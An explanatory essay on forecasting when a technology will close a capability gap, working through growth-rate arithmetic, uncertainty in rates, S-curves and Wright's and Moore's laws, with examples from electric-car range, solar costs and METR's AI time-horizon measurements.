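# Forecasting When a Technology Will Close a Capability Gap

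## What is a capability gap, and why does it not give a date?

A capability gap is the distance between what a technology can do now and what a given use requires. Carmakers, investors and governments want to know when such gaps will close, such as when an electric car will go as far as a petrol one or when a computer program will do a particular job without help. Forecasters try to give a date or, better, probabilities for a range of dates. Past data are some help because many technologies improve at a fairly regular pace. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used past data to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, compared the forecasts with actual costs, and found that long-run trends tend to be consistent. But one technology may improve many times faster than another, so two gaps of equal size can close decades apart.

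### The basic terms

Electric cars, for example, have had shorter ranges than petrol cars. When modern electric cars came on to the American market in model year 2011, the four available models had a median range of 68 miles on a charge (U.S. Department of Energy, *In Model Year 2022, the Longest-Range EV Reached 520 Miles*, 2023). The median for model year 2024 was 283 miles, a record at the time (U.S. Department of Energy, *Median EV Range in Model Year 2024 Reached a Record High*, 2024). The median for petrol cars was 403 miles in model year 2021 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Model Year 2021 All-Electric Vehicles Had a Median Driving Range about 60%*, 2022).

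Suppose someone asks when the median electric car will match that petrol figure. The *requirement*, the level of performance at which the stated use becomes possible, is 403 miles. The *scale*, the unit for both performance and requirement, is miles on one charge or one tank. The *capability gap* in model year 2024 is 120 miles. The gap is usually more helpful as a ratio, and here the requirement is 1.42 times the present level.

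The *improvement rate* is the proportional change in performance per year. In formulas it is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of performance, so equal percentage gains count equally wherever they start. An increase from 68 to 283 miles in 13 years gives a rate of 0.11, or growth of between 11 and 12% a year. The *doubling time* is how long performance takes to double at that rate. It equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate, here 6.3 years. For modest growth, Kucharski recommends the "rule of 72" in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, which estimates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth per period. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, a steady improvement rate is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

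### Two arguments from the size of the gap

People often go from a capability gap to a date without mentioning the rate of progress. Some argue that a capability is far off because the technology doesn't have it yet. In February 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, unveiled AlphaCode, a program that placed about midway among human entrants in programming contests. Dzmitry Bahdanau, a researcher at the software company ServiceNow, told Tech Monitor that AI coding at the level of a skilled human was "still light-years away". Light-years measure distance, so the remark describes the size of the gap. To conclude that the wait will be long, a listener must also assume that progress is slow compared with the gap.

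The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, here 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. On tasks that mostly involve software, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes, with a wide margin of error, for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. That is a ninetyfold rise in under three years. *The AI Progress Paradox* jokes that people often confidently predict AI will need a long time to do something, and it then does it about three days later, though the essay itself still leaned towards decades for human-level AI.

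A sceptic can make a stronger case by giving a reason to expect slow progress. In the same Tech Monitor article, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that AlphaCode generated up to millions of candidate programs and filtered them down to ten, and that the number of candidates it needed would probably grow exponentially with the length of the program. His argument applied only to that method, and another method could avoid the problem.

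A technology that seems nearly there may still be far from closing the gap. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collects failed forecasts about driverless cars. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million fully self-driving ones within a year. Neither had happened by mid-2021, when Mitchell wrote. She connects such errors with the first-step fallacy, the assumption that every improvement is a step along a continuum that ends at the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

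A monkey climbing a tree gets nearer the moon, perhaps quickly, but it can't keep climbing past the top of the tree. Someone who says a technology is "nearly there" is assuming that whatever closed most of the gap will close the rest at about the same speed. Sometimes it will, but being close to the goal isn't evidence either way.

Like distance alone, speed alone does not give a date. In late 2024, *AI is Racing Forward* objected to a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that if you "eyeball" the rate of progress, human-level AI seems due by 2026 or 2027. The essay accepted the rate but disputed the distance, comparing AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. The objection is fair in form, but the essay did not estimate the distance, so saying that human-level AI is "not near" gives no more of a date than saying it is "near".

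NASA engineers ran into the same problem and split the question in two. The agency's technology readiness levels grade how far a technology has come, from early concept to proven use. *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, part of NASA's systems engineering guidance, pairs that grade with a separate judgment of how hard it will be to move up. Mankins (1998), in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, had proposed such a measure with five grades, each giving the probability that a normal research effort succeeds. Doubling the thrust of an existing engine with the same propellant has a 99% chance of success. A radio device at five times the usual frequency, which may have to work on different physical principles, has an 80% chance, and one at ten times the frequency has a 50% chance. A goal that needs a fundamental breakthrough has a 10 to 20% chance.

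Readiness levels cannot be used in a formula to calculate dates because they form an ordinal scale (Bakke and Haskins, 2018), with an order but no fixed spacing between levels. Level 6 is above level 3, but it makes no sense to call a technology at level 6 twice as ready as one at level 3.

### From gap and rate to a time

Where the scale does support ratios, the arithmetic is short. Farmer and Lafond write steady exponential progress as

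p_t = p_0 · e^(μt)

where p_0 is the level today, p_t the level after t years and μ the improvement rate. Put the requirement in place of p_t, take logarithms of both sides, and solve for t:

time = ln(requirement / present level) / rate

The same formula works for costs, which improve by falling. The logarithm and the rate are then both negative, and the signs cancel.

For the cars, ln(403/283) is 0.35, and dividing by 0.11 gives a little over three years from model year 2024. But 0.11 is the average rate since 2011, and much of the gain came early. The median had already passed 250 miles in model year 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Median Driving Range of All-Electric Vehicles Tops 250 Miles* (2021). From then to 2024 the rate was at most 0.03, which means closing the same 120-mile gap would take more than eleven years.

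A larger gap shows the dependence on the rate more clearly. A technology that must improve a thousandfold needs about ten doublings. If performance doubles every 4 months, the gap closes in 3.3 years. It takes 5.8 years at 7 months per doubling, and 15 years at 18 months. These rates are realistic. METR finds a doubling time of about 7 months for AI time horizons over 2019 to 2025, and a little over 4 months for models since 2023. Farmer and Lafond cite 18 months for computing speed under Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips.

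Most technologies are slower. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and a thousandfold fall at that pace takes about 66 years. When costs are flat or rising, the formula gives no date, however small the gap. The price of coal, after inflation, has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has roughly doubled or tripled since the early plants.

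### If progress is linear

All this assumes that performance grows exponentially. If it grows linearly instead, a technology that goes from 1 unit to 2 in its first seven months will gain one more unit every seven months after that. Going from 1 unit to 1,000 would take 999 such steps, or about 583 years.

| Time for the first doubling | Thousandfold gap, steady exponential progress | Thousandfold gap, steady linear progress |
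|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 333 years |
| 7 months | 5.8 years | 583 years |
| 18 months | 15 years | about 1,500 years |

Repeated doubling eventually overtakes linear growth even when the linear step is larger. In a comparison in the review Inference, two series start at one. After ten steps, the series that adds ten each time reaches 101, while the series that doubles reaches 1,024.

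The shape of the curve matters much less for a small gap than for a gap of a factor of a thousand. The median electric car, for example, needs to increase its range by a factor of 1.4. It gained 13 miles in the last year of the record and has 120 to go. If it keeps gaining 13 miles a year, that will take about nine years; if it keeps gaining the same percentage, it will take seven and a half.

*Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reviews a wide body of experiments showing that people systematically underestimate exponential growth. In experiments described in the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, Nathan Meikle found the same bias in judgments of AI. His subjects also tended to reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

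Professional forecasters can make the linear assumption too. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls that in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the way to human-level ability the field had covered in 20 years, and extrapolated their answers to a century or more. For tasks that current systems cannot do at all, a straight line through near-zero test scores can put success decades or centuries away. Erdil thinks such dates are worthless, because scores do not rise in straight lines. The exponential formula fails here too, because if the present level is zero, the ratio of requirement to present level is infinite. Erdil instead measures progress in computation. He estimates that developers can already match the computation that a human brain uses to learn and perform most tasks, but lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. So he asks how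 much computation it might take to find one, with an upper limit of 10^45 operations based on the evolution of the brain, and how fast the total that developers have used is growing. This gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he considers too low. The result rests on the large assumption that the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between what developers have used so far and that limit.

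### What else the date depends on

A date depends on the rate of progress as well as the gap, and the rate is itself an estimate. METR's figure for models since 2024 is a doubling every 89 days, which would reduce the time needed to close the thousandfold gap to 2.4 years. A forecast of the date has to reflect the uncertainty in the rate.

The closing date also depends on whether the rate of improvement persists. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-shaped curves that flatten out) is technically true, but the slogan doesn't give a date for the flattening. The flattening matters to a forecast only if it happens before the technology reaches the required level. Farmer and Lafond found clear cases of *structural breaks*, lasting changes in an improvement rate, but these were not so large or so common as to make forecasting useless.

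The scale affects the forecast even when the technology doesn't change. When METR revised its set of test tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the AI models in both samples were mostly the same. That shortens the forecast for closing a thousandfold gap from 4.5 years to 3.6.

Finally, the requirement has to stay the same. The 403 miles in the car example is the figure for model year 2021, and petrol cars may improve too. Requirements can also fall. In *Expected and Unexpected Developments in Quantum Computing*, Jaques (2025) dates the breaking of a common encryption standard to 2088 or 2052, depending on the growth rate, but warns that the estimate behind both dates probably overstates the difficulty of the task.

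Working forecasts separate these things. For example, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates the time horizon an AI system would need, the current doubling time, and how the doubling time will change.

### Capability and adoption

A capability gap closes when performance reaches the requirement, even if the result is unaffordable, illegal or little used. Electric cars had closed the gap with the median petrol car's range by model year 2021, when the longest-range electric model could travel 405 miles, two miles more than the median petrol car. The median electric model could still travel only 234 miles.

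Price often holds up the next step. Erdil cites an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that only 23% of the tasks open to automation by computer vision would be worth automating at current cost. A regulator may also withhold approval from a machine that meets every technical requirement. Users also need time to find out what a new capability is good for. *AI is Racing Forward* guessed in 2024 that if all development of AI models stopped that day, people would still spend a decade finding applications for the existing ones. Even NASA, which has good reason to want its new technology used, reports that bringing it into a project often causes delays and cost overruns, and occasionally cancellation.

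Where capability ends and adoption begins depends on the question. If a use is only possible below a certain price, then price is part of the requirement, and cost per watt is as good a measure as miles per charge. The forecaster then has to choose carefully which cost to track. Farmer and Lafond point out that solar modules have become cheaper faster than the rest of a solar installation, so modules can reach a target price well before solar electricity reaches its own.

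## How do a gap and an uncertain rate become a range of dates?

Suppose a technology must improve a thousandfold before some use becomes possible, and its performance doubles every 12 months. A thousandfold improvement is almost exactly ten doublings, so the formula gives ten years. But no forecaster knows the gap or the doubling time that precisely. Progress will also be faster in some years than in others, and the trend itself may change. Each of these uncertainties turns the single date into a range, and some matter far more than others.

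### Errors in the gap and errors in the rate

If the forecaster has set the requirement ten times too low, the true gap is ten-thousandfold, or 13.3 doublings, and it closes in 13.3 years instead of 10. If the requirement is right but the technology improves at half the assumed rate, each doubling takes 24 months and the gap closes in 20 years. The requirement would have to be a thousand times too low to cause the same delay.

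The difference comes from the logarithm in the formula. Multiplying the requirement by ten adds 3.3 doublings whether the gap was originally tenfold or a millionfold, and at one doubling a year that moves the date 3.3 years later. The rate is outside the logarithm and applies to every doubling, so an error in it multiplies the whole forecast time. The present level of performance is inside the logarithm with the requirement, so mismeasuring it by a factor of ten also shifts the date by 3.3 years at that rate.

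This matters for time horizons, which are hard to measure. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is eleven times the bottom, a difference of only 3.5 doublings. If horizons double every 12 months, the interval covers 3.5 years of possible dates. At the pace METR finds for models since 2023, it covers about 15 months.

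*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, argues that METR's horizons at an 80% success rate are about ten times too long. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model put these horizons at about twice METR's estimates. Even on the reanalysis's figures, the correction delays the forecast dates by only 10 to 20 months.

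Revisions to the rate change the forecast dates more. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's estimate of yearly growth has risen from about 3.3-fold to tenfold, which nearly halves the forecast time to close a gap of any size.

### A range of doubling times

In the earlier example of a technology that doubles every 12 months, the forecaster might instead treat 12 months as the median, with an 80% chance that the true doubling time is between 6 and 24 months. A lognormal distribution fits this description. It is a bell curve for the logarithm of the doubling time, which makes "half as long" and "twice as long" equally likely errors. The closing time is ten times the doubling time, so it is also lognormal, with a median of 10 years and an 80% interval from 5 to 20 years.

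The mean is later than the median, at about 11.6 years. Fast progress can bring the date forward by ten years at the very most, but slow progress can delay it by twenty or thirty, and those long delays pull up the average. (For a lognormal distribution the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here σ is 0.54, and the multiplier is 1.16.)

A forecaster should work out a closing time for each possible rate and then combine the times. Averaging the rates first gives too early a date, because a high rate raises the average a good deal but shortens the wait by only a few years. Suppose the gap is ten doublings and the doubling time is either 6 months or 24, with equal probability. The technology then makes either 2 doublings a year or half a doubling, so the gap closes in either 5 years or 20, an average of 12.5. The average rate is 1.25 doublings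 a year, which would close the gap in 8 years. With the full lognormal distribution, the average rate is 1.16 doublings a year, which gives about 8.6 years, but the chance that the gap has closed by then is only 39%.

Uncertainty about the requirement widens the range of dates only slightly. Suppose the forecaster also thinks, again with 80% confidence, that the requirement could be up to ten times higher or lower. The interval then widens from 5–20 years to about 4.5–21.

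The lognormal distribution rules out the possibility that progress stops. If the forecaster instead uses a normal distribution for the rate, some of it will lie close to zero, where the gap takes centuries to close, and the mean closing time becomes infinite, though the median stays finite. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem with costs. When the rate is uncertain, the expected cost grows without limit as the forecast reaches further ahead. They forecast the median cost instead, which also meant they didn't have to estimate the size of the fluctuations.

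### Good years and bad years

So far each possible rate has been perfectly smooth. Real technologies have years in which little happens and years in which a lot does. One way to allow for this is to assume a fixed trend line with scatter around it, so that a technology that falls behind in a bad year is soon back on the line. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that lost ground stays lost. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

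y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm in year t, μ is the improvement rate and n_t is that year's random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate and the forecast becomes less certain further into the future. The same equation works for performance, with a positive μ.

The date when the gap closes is then a *first-passage time*, the time at which a fluctuating quantity first reaches a given level. If the shocks arrive continuously, this time has a known distribution. Write g for the gap as a logarithm, ln(requirement / present level), and σ for the standard deviation of a year's shocks. The probability density of closing at time t is

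f(t) = g / (σ√(2πt³)) · exp(−(g − μt)² / (2σ²t))

Schrödinger published this formula in 1915, according to *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), a cosmology paper that uses it. Tweedie later named it the inverse Gaussian distribution. The ordinary Gaussian, or bell curve, describes where a randomly moving particle will be at a fixed time, and the inverse Gaussian describes when it will first reach a fixed place. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to communication by drifting particles, adds that the particle is certain to arrive eventually as long as the drift is positive. The mean and variance are simple:

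mean = g / μ

variance = gσ² / μ³

The mean closing time is the same as it would be without shocks. For ten doublings, g is 6.93. With a 12-month doubling time, μ is 0.693, so the mean is 10 years. Let σ be 0.5, so that a typical shock multiplies or divides the year's performance by about 1.65. Performance then falls in about one year in twelve. The variance is 6.93 × 0.25 / 0.333, or 5.2, so the standard deviation is about 2.3 years. The 80% interval is 7.3 to 13 years.

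This distribution gives the chance that performance has reached the requirement at some point by a given date, while a forecast of performance at that date gives the chance that it is above the requirement then. Ten years from now, the first chance is 54% and the second is 50%, because performance may reach the requirement and then slip back. The first figure is the relevant one where an achievement lasts, as when someone has built a machine that works and can build another. It is too optimistic for a buyer who needs the price to stay low.

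A shock of 0.5 is realistic for a technology improving this fast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also fluctuate more, and the two curves they fitted to this relationship imply yearly shocks of about 0.4 to 0.55 at a 12-month doubling time. But only five of their 53 technologies improved at even half that pace, so this range is based on few cases. They also found that a bad year tends to follow a bad year. Accounting for this roughly doubled their predicted squared errors, and it would raise the standard deviation in the example from 2.3 years to about 3.1.

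Shocks matter most for small gaps, because good and bad years partly cancel over a long period. For a gap of one doubling, the mean time is one year and the standard deviation is 0.7 years. For ten doublings, the mean is ten times as long, but the standard deviation is only about three times as large. An error in the rate does not cancel. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) divides the expected squared error of a cost forecast into accumulated shocks, which grow in proportion to the time ahead, and error in the estimated rate, which grows with the square of that time. In the example, the rate already contributes much more uncertainty than the shocks do. Adding shocks of 0.5 a year to the uncertain doubling time widens the 80% interval only from 5–20 years to about 4.7–20.5.

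### When each doubling is faster or slower than the last

Now leave out the shocks and let the rate change. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings take

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.5 years

If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the doublings take 15.9 years in total. A modest change in each doubling time shifts the date by years in either direction, and by more for larger gaps. A millionfold gap takes 8.8 years to close if the doublings speed up and 57 years if they slow down.

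On the accelerating path, the doubling times never add up to more than 10 years, however many there are, because their sum approaches the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each later one shrinks, here 1 / 0.1. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into ten years, and performance would become infinite at the end of them, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No technology can do this, so the pattern must break before the ten years are up.

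The most famous forecast of this kind is *Doomsday*, on world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 population estimates covering about two thousand years and found that the doubling time had been shrinking. They fitted a curve on which population is almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left before a final date, so each doubling takes half the remaining time. The curve had a typical error of 7% and put the final date in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They suggested that growth accelerated because people who can communicate cooperate, and do so better in larger numbers.

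According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve was closer to the actual population in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections were, and population began to fall behind it only around 1993, partly because birth rates declined. The predicted day, 13 November 2026, has passed. Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, re-examines the pattern with data up to 2023 in a paper titled "The End of Hyperbolic Growth".

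The curve also predicts when population would reach particular levels, with five billion people in about 1990 and eight billion in about 2004. The actual years were 1987 and 2022. A curve that eventually predicts something impossible may still give good dates for a requirement close to the current level, but the fit didn't show how far ahead the curve was reliable. Some forecasts of automated AI research also use shrinking doubling times and run the same risk.

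### Ceilings

Progress may instead follow an S-curve. The standard version is the logistic curve, on which performance y grows at the rate

y′ = k · y · (1 − y/L)

where L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential at rate k. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks to zero and so does growth. Halfway to the ceiling comes the inflection point, where yearly gains stop getting larger and begin to get smaller.

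How much an S-curve delays the date depends on how far the ceiling is above the requirement. For the same thousandfold gap and an initial doubling time of one year, a ceiling at twice the requirement means the technology arrives in about 11 years, one year later than with steady exponential growth. If the ceiling is 10% above the requirement, arrival takes 13.4 years, and if it is 1% above, 16.6 years. If the ceiling is 10% below the requirement, the gap never closes. Expecting an S-curve therefore does little to narrow the range of dates unless the forecaster has some reason to put the ceiling at a particular level.

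The table compares these paths, without shocks. Performance starts at 1.

| Path | Performance after 5 years | Thousandfold gap closes | Millionfold gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every year | 32 | 10 years | 20 years |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 96 | 6.5 years | 8.8 years |
| Each doubling 10% slower | 19 | 15.9 years | 57 years |
| S-curve with ceiling at 2,000 | 31.5 | 11 years | never |
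| S-curve with ceiling at 900 | 30.9 | never | never |

### What early data can tell

After five years, the two S-curves in the table are within 4% of steady doubling, while the accelerating path is at three times the steady one. But shocks with an annual standard deviation of 0.5 log units accumulate to a standard deviation of 1.1 over five years, which is also a factor of three. A forecaster who sees performance at 96 therefore can't tell an accelerating technology from a steady one that has had moderately favorable shocks. From 96, the gap will close in 18 months if the technology is accelerating and in a little over three years if it is steady.

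S-curves are even harder to forecast. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data give good information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling, because the force that slows growth has barely begun to act. They construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling. Below that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements would not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. In a logistic curve, the ceiling does slightly affect the early data, but noise easily hides the effect, and a forecaster rarely knows that the true curve is logistic.

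Fitting an S-curve anyway tends to produce a forecast that levels off too early and too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that the fitted inflection point tends to fall close to the present, and the fitted ceiling at about twice the present level. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. Forecasts of "peak oil" are a long-running example. In 1956 Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production has continued to rise.

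Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow sharply. Knowing something about the process from outside the data is better still. In one experiment they simulated an S-curve with a ceiling of 1, took five noisy points from before its inflection, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These results overstate how accurate such estimates are, because they assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

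In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but they measured the error in raw task lengths, where the last few models account for most of the total, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of those lengths. They claimed only that the data could not rule out that progress was levelling off.

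A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this one, with its inflection in June 2025, allowed only one more doubling after that date. That ceiling now looks too low, which is the usual bias. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart still showed exponential growth at its last update, in May 2026.

Ge and colleagues also offered a version that is harder to dismiss, in which overall capability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for the "reasoning" that developers later added through training. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection, and then level off. A long exponential trend may therefore depend on a new breakthrough arriving each time the gains from an old one slow. They estimated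 that the reasoning curve would reach its inflection in June 2026, just after METR's chart ends, so the chart can't be used to test that estimate.

The reanalysis of METR's results compared four kinds of curve: exponential, two that can accelerate, and one with a ceiling. All four fitted the data about equally well. The exponential gave mid-2032 as the date when AI reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work, and one of the accelerating curves gave late 2029. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached that horizon. In the one model that allowed growth to be either faster or slower than exponential, the data favoured faster. But when the author tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, the estimated date of the singularity stayed close to his initial assumption.

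Even visible acceleration can come from measuring progress by task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. A series of models will seem to speed up as it passes through the easier range, even if underlying progress is steady.

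Since the data often fit several curves, a forecaster has to give each curve a probability, based on what is known about the technology, and combine the resulting dates. The forecast also has to include the chance that the gap never closes. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the ceiling is below the requirement, and that otherwise the doubling time is uncertain as before, with a median of 12 months. The median closing time rises only from 10 years to about 12, but the chance of closing within 20 years falls from 90% to 72%, and there is no date by which the gap is 90% likely to have closed.

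## How steady are improvement rates, and what changes them?

Researchers test whether improvement rates persist by using *hindcasts*. They choose a past date, make a forecast using only the data available then, and compare it with what happened. Most hindcasts use cost records, which are easier to find and to compare across technologies than other records. These hindcasts show that rates are usually steady enough for a ten-year forecast to be useful, though with wide margins of error. It is much less clear why a rate rises or falls.

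### Time or production

Forecasters mostly use one of two rules to extend a cost trend. *Moore's law*, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every year. (Gordon Moore's own prediction was that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.) *Wright's law*, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that an industry learns by doing. As formulas:

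Moore's law: cost = B · e^(−rt)

Wright's law: cost = B · x^(−w)

Here t is time, r is the improvement rate, x is cumulative production, w measures how strongly cost responds to production, and B is a constant. Lafond and colleagues estimate w at 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or about 0.77, a fall of 23%.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these two laws with four alternatives. Goddard's rule used only annual production, assuming that all savings came from economies of scale. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined annual with cumulative production, and Nordhaus combined cumulative production with time. The fourth was Wright's law with a one-year delay. The comparison covered 62 technologies, from chemicals and computer hardware to beer, with 10 to 39 years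 of data on each. For every technology and starting year, the team fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse at short range, and Moore's law did a little worse at long range, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it. This is overfitting, in which a formula with more adjustable parts matches chance patterns in a short record that don't recur. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) lists overfitting among the common faults of energy forecasts.

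Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two leading laws might be so hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then x = e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes

cost = B · e^(−wgt)

This is Moore's law with r = wg. In the solar data of Lafond and colleagues, cumulative production grew at a rate of g = 0.318 a year. Multiplying by w = 0.38 gives r = 0.121, the rate at which the cost fell. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology they examined.

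Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 technologies, using actual figures for future production in the Wright's law forecasts, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, these forecasts were only slightly better than those based on time alone. Cumulative production adds up many years of output, so good and bad years largely average out. By their formula, if production grows by 10% a year with random shocks of about 10%, cumulative production has shocks of only about 2%. It therefore grows at an almost steady rate, and knowing it adds little to a forecast based on time. Telling the laws apart would require data on many technologies whose production stalled or suddenly sped up, and Nagy and colleagues did not have enough of them.

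### When production slows

Wright's law and Moore's law give very different dates once production stops growing at its old pace. Cumulative production of solar modules doubled about every 2.2 years in the data, and at that pace both laws imply that a tenfold fall in cost takes 19 years. If the doubling time lengthened to seven years, Wright's law would give 61 years and Moore's law would still give 19.

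Growth in solar production will have to slow down. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios. They regard the choice between the laws as an open question, but the difference between the two forecasts is small compared with the uncertainty in either one.

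A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to forecast production, which is hard. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) give a 90% interval of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours for the world's solar electricity in 2050, a sixteenfold range. If cumulative production of modules were equally uncertain, an exponent of 0.38 would give a nearly threefold range of module costs, even if the law itself held exactly.

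The choice also matters to governments because, if production drives cost down, they can speed up progress by buying more. But a correlation between production and cost doesn't establish this, because people also buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues accept that the direction of causation is unsettled, and they cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved quickly with hardly any commercial production.

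The Second World War offers a better test, since governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because prices had dropped. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, a study of wartime production by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that extra demand lowered prices, as Wright's law predicts. The study also found that a simple time trend forecast prices about equally well. Production therefore seems to be one cause of falling costs, but probably not the only one.

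### Fast technologies are also erratic

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall at the 10% level. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar. Among the 53, the slowest improved by about 1% a year, and most of the chemicals improved by 2 to 12%. The small, fast group consisted of computer hardware, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

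| Technology | Years of data | Improvement rate | Time for cost to halve | Standard deviation of yearly shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 17 months | 0.24 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 7 years | 0.15 |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | 0.04 | 17 years | 0.05 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 0.02 | over 30 years | 0.08 |

The rates and shocks are in logarithms, so a rate of 0.50 a year means the cost falls by 39% a year. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to the shocks. One is a straight line, in which the size of the shocks equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate, and it accounts for 87% of the variation between technologies. They knew of no reason to expect faster-improving technologies to fluctuate more, but they suggest that research investment may trade risk against return, as financial investment does, or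 that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

Technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, but their costs rise less often. On the fitted line, a technology that improves at a rate of 0.5 a year has shocks of 0.4, so its cost rises in about one year in ten. At a rate of 0.02, the shocks are about 0.035, and the cost rises in more than one year in four. For a slow technology, a few bad years are therefore weak evidence that the trend has ended.

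### How wrong a forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond worked out how far a forecast should miss if technologies really do follow a random walk with a steady underlying rate. Suppose a forecaster estimates the rate from the last m yearly changes and forecasts t years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of a year's shocks, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is K² times

A = t + t²/m

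The first term is for future shocks, which contribute a variance of K² each year. Better data cannot reduce it.

The second term accounts for error in the estimated rate. The estimate is an average of m noisy yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m, and forecasting t years ahead multiplies that variance by t². The two terms are equal when t = m, meaning the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, error in the estimated rate adds more variance than the shocks do.

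With five years of data and a ten-year forecast, A is 10 + 100/5, or 30. The second term comes from not knowing the rate and makes up two thirds of the total.

| Yearly changes in the data (m) | A, 10 years ahead | Share due to the rate | A, 20 years ahead | Share due to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 67% | 100 | 80% |
| 16 | 16.3 | 38% | 45 | 56% |
| 33 | 13.0 | 23% | 32.1 | 38% |

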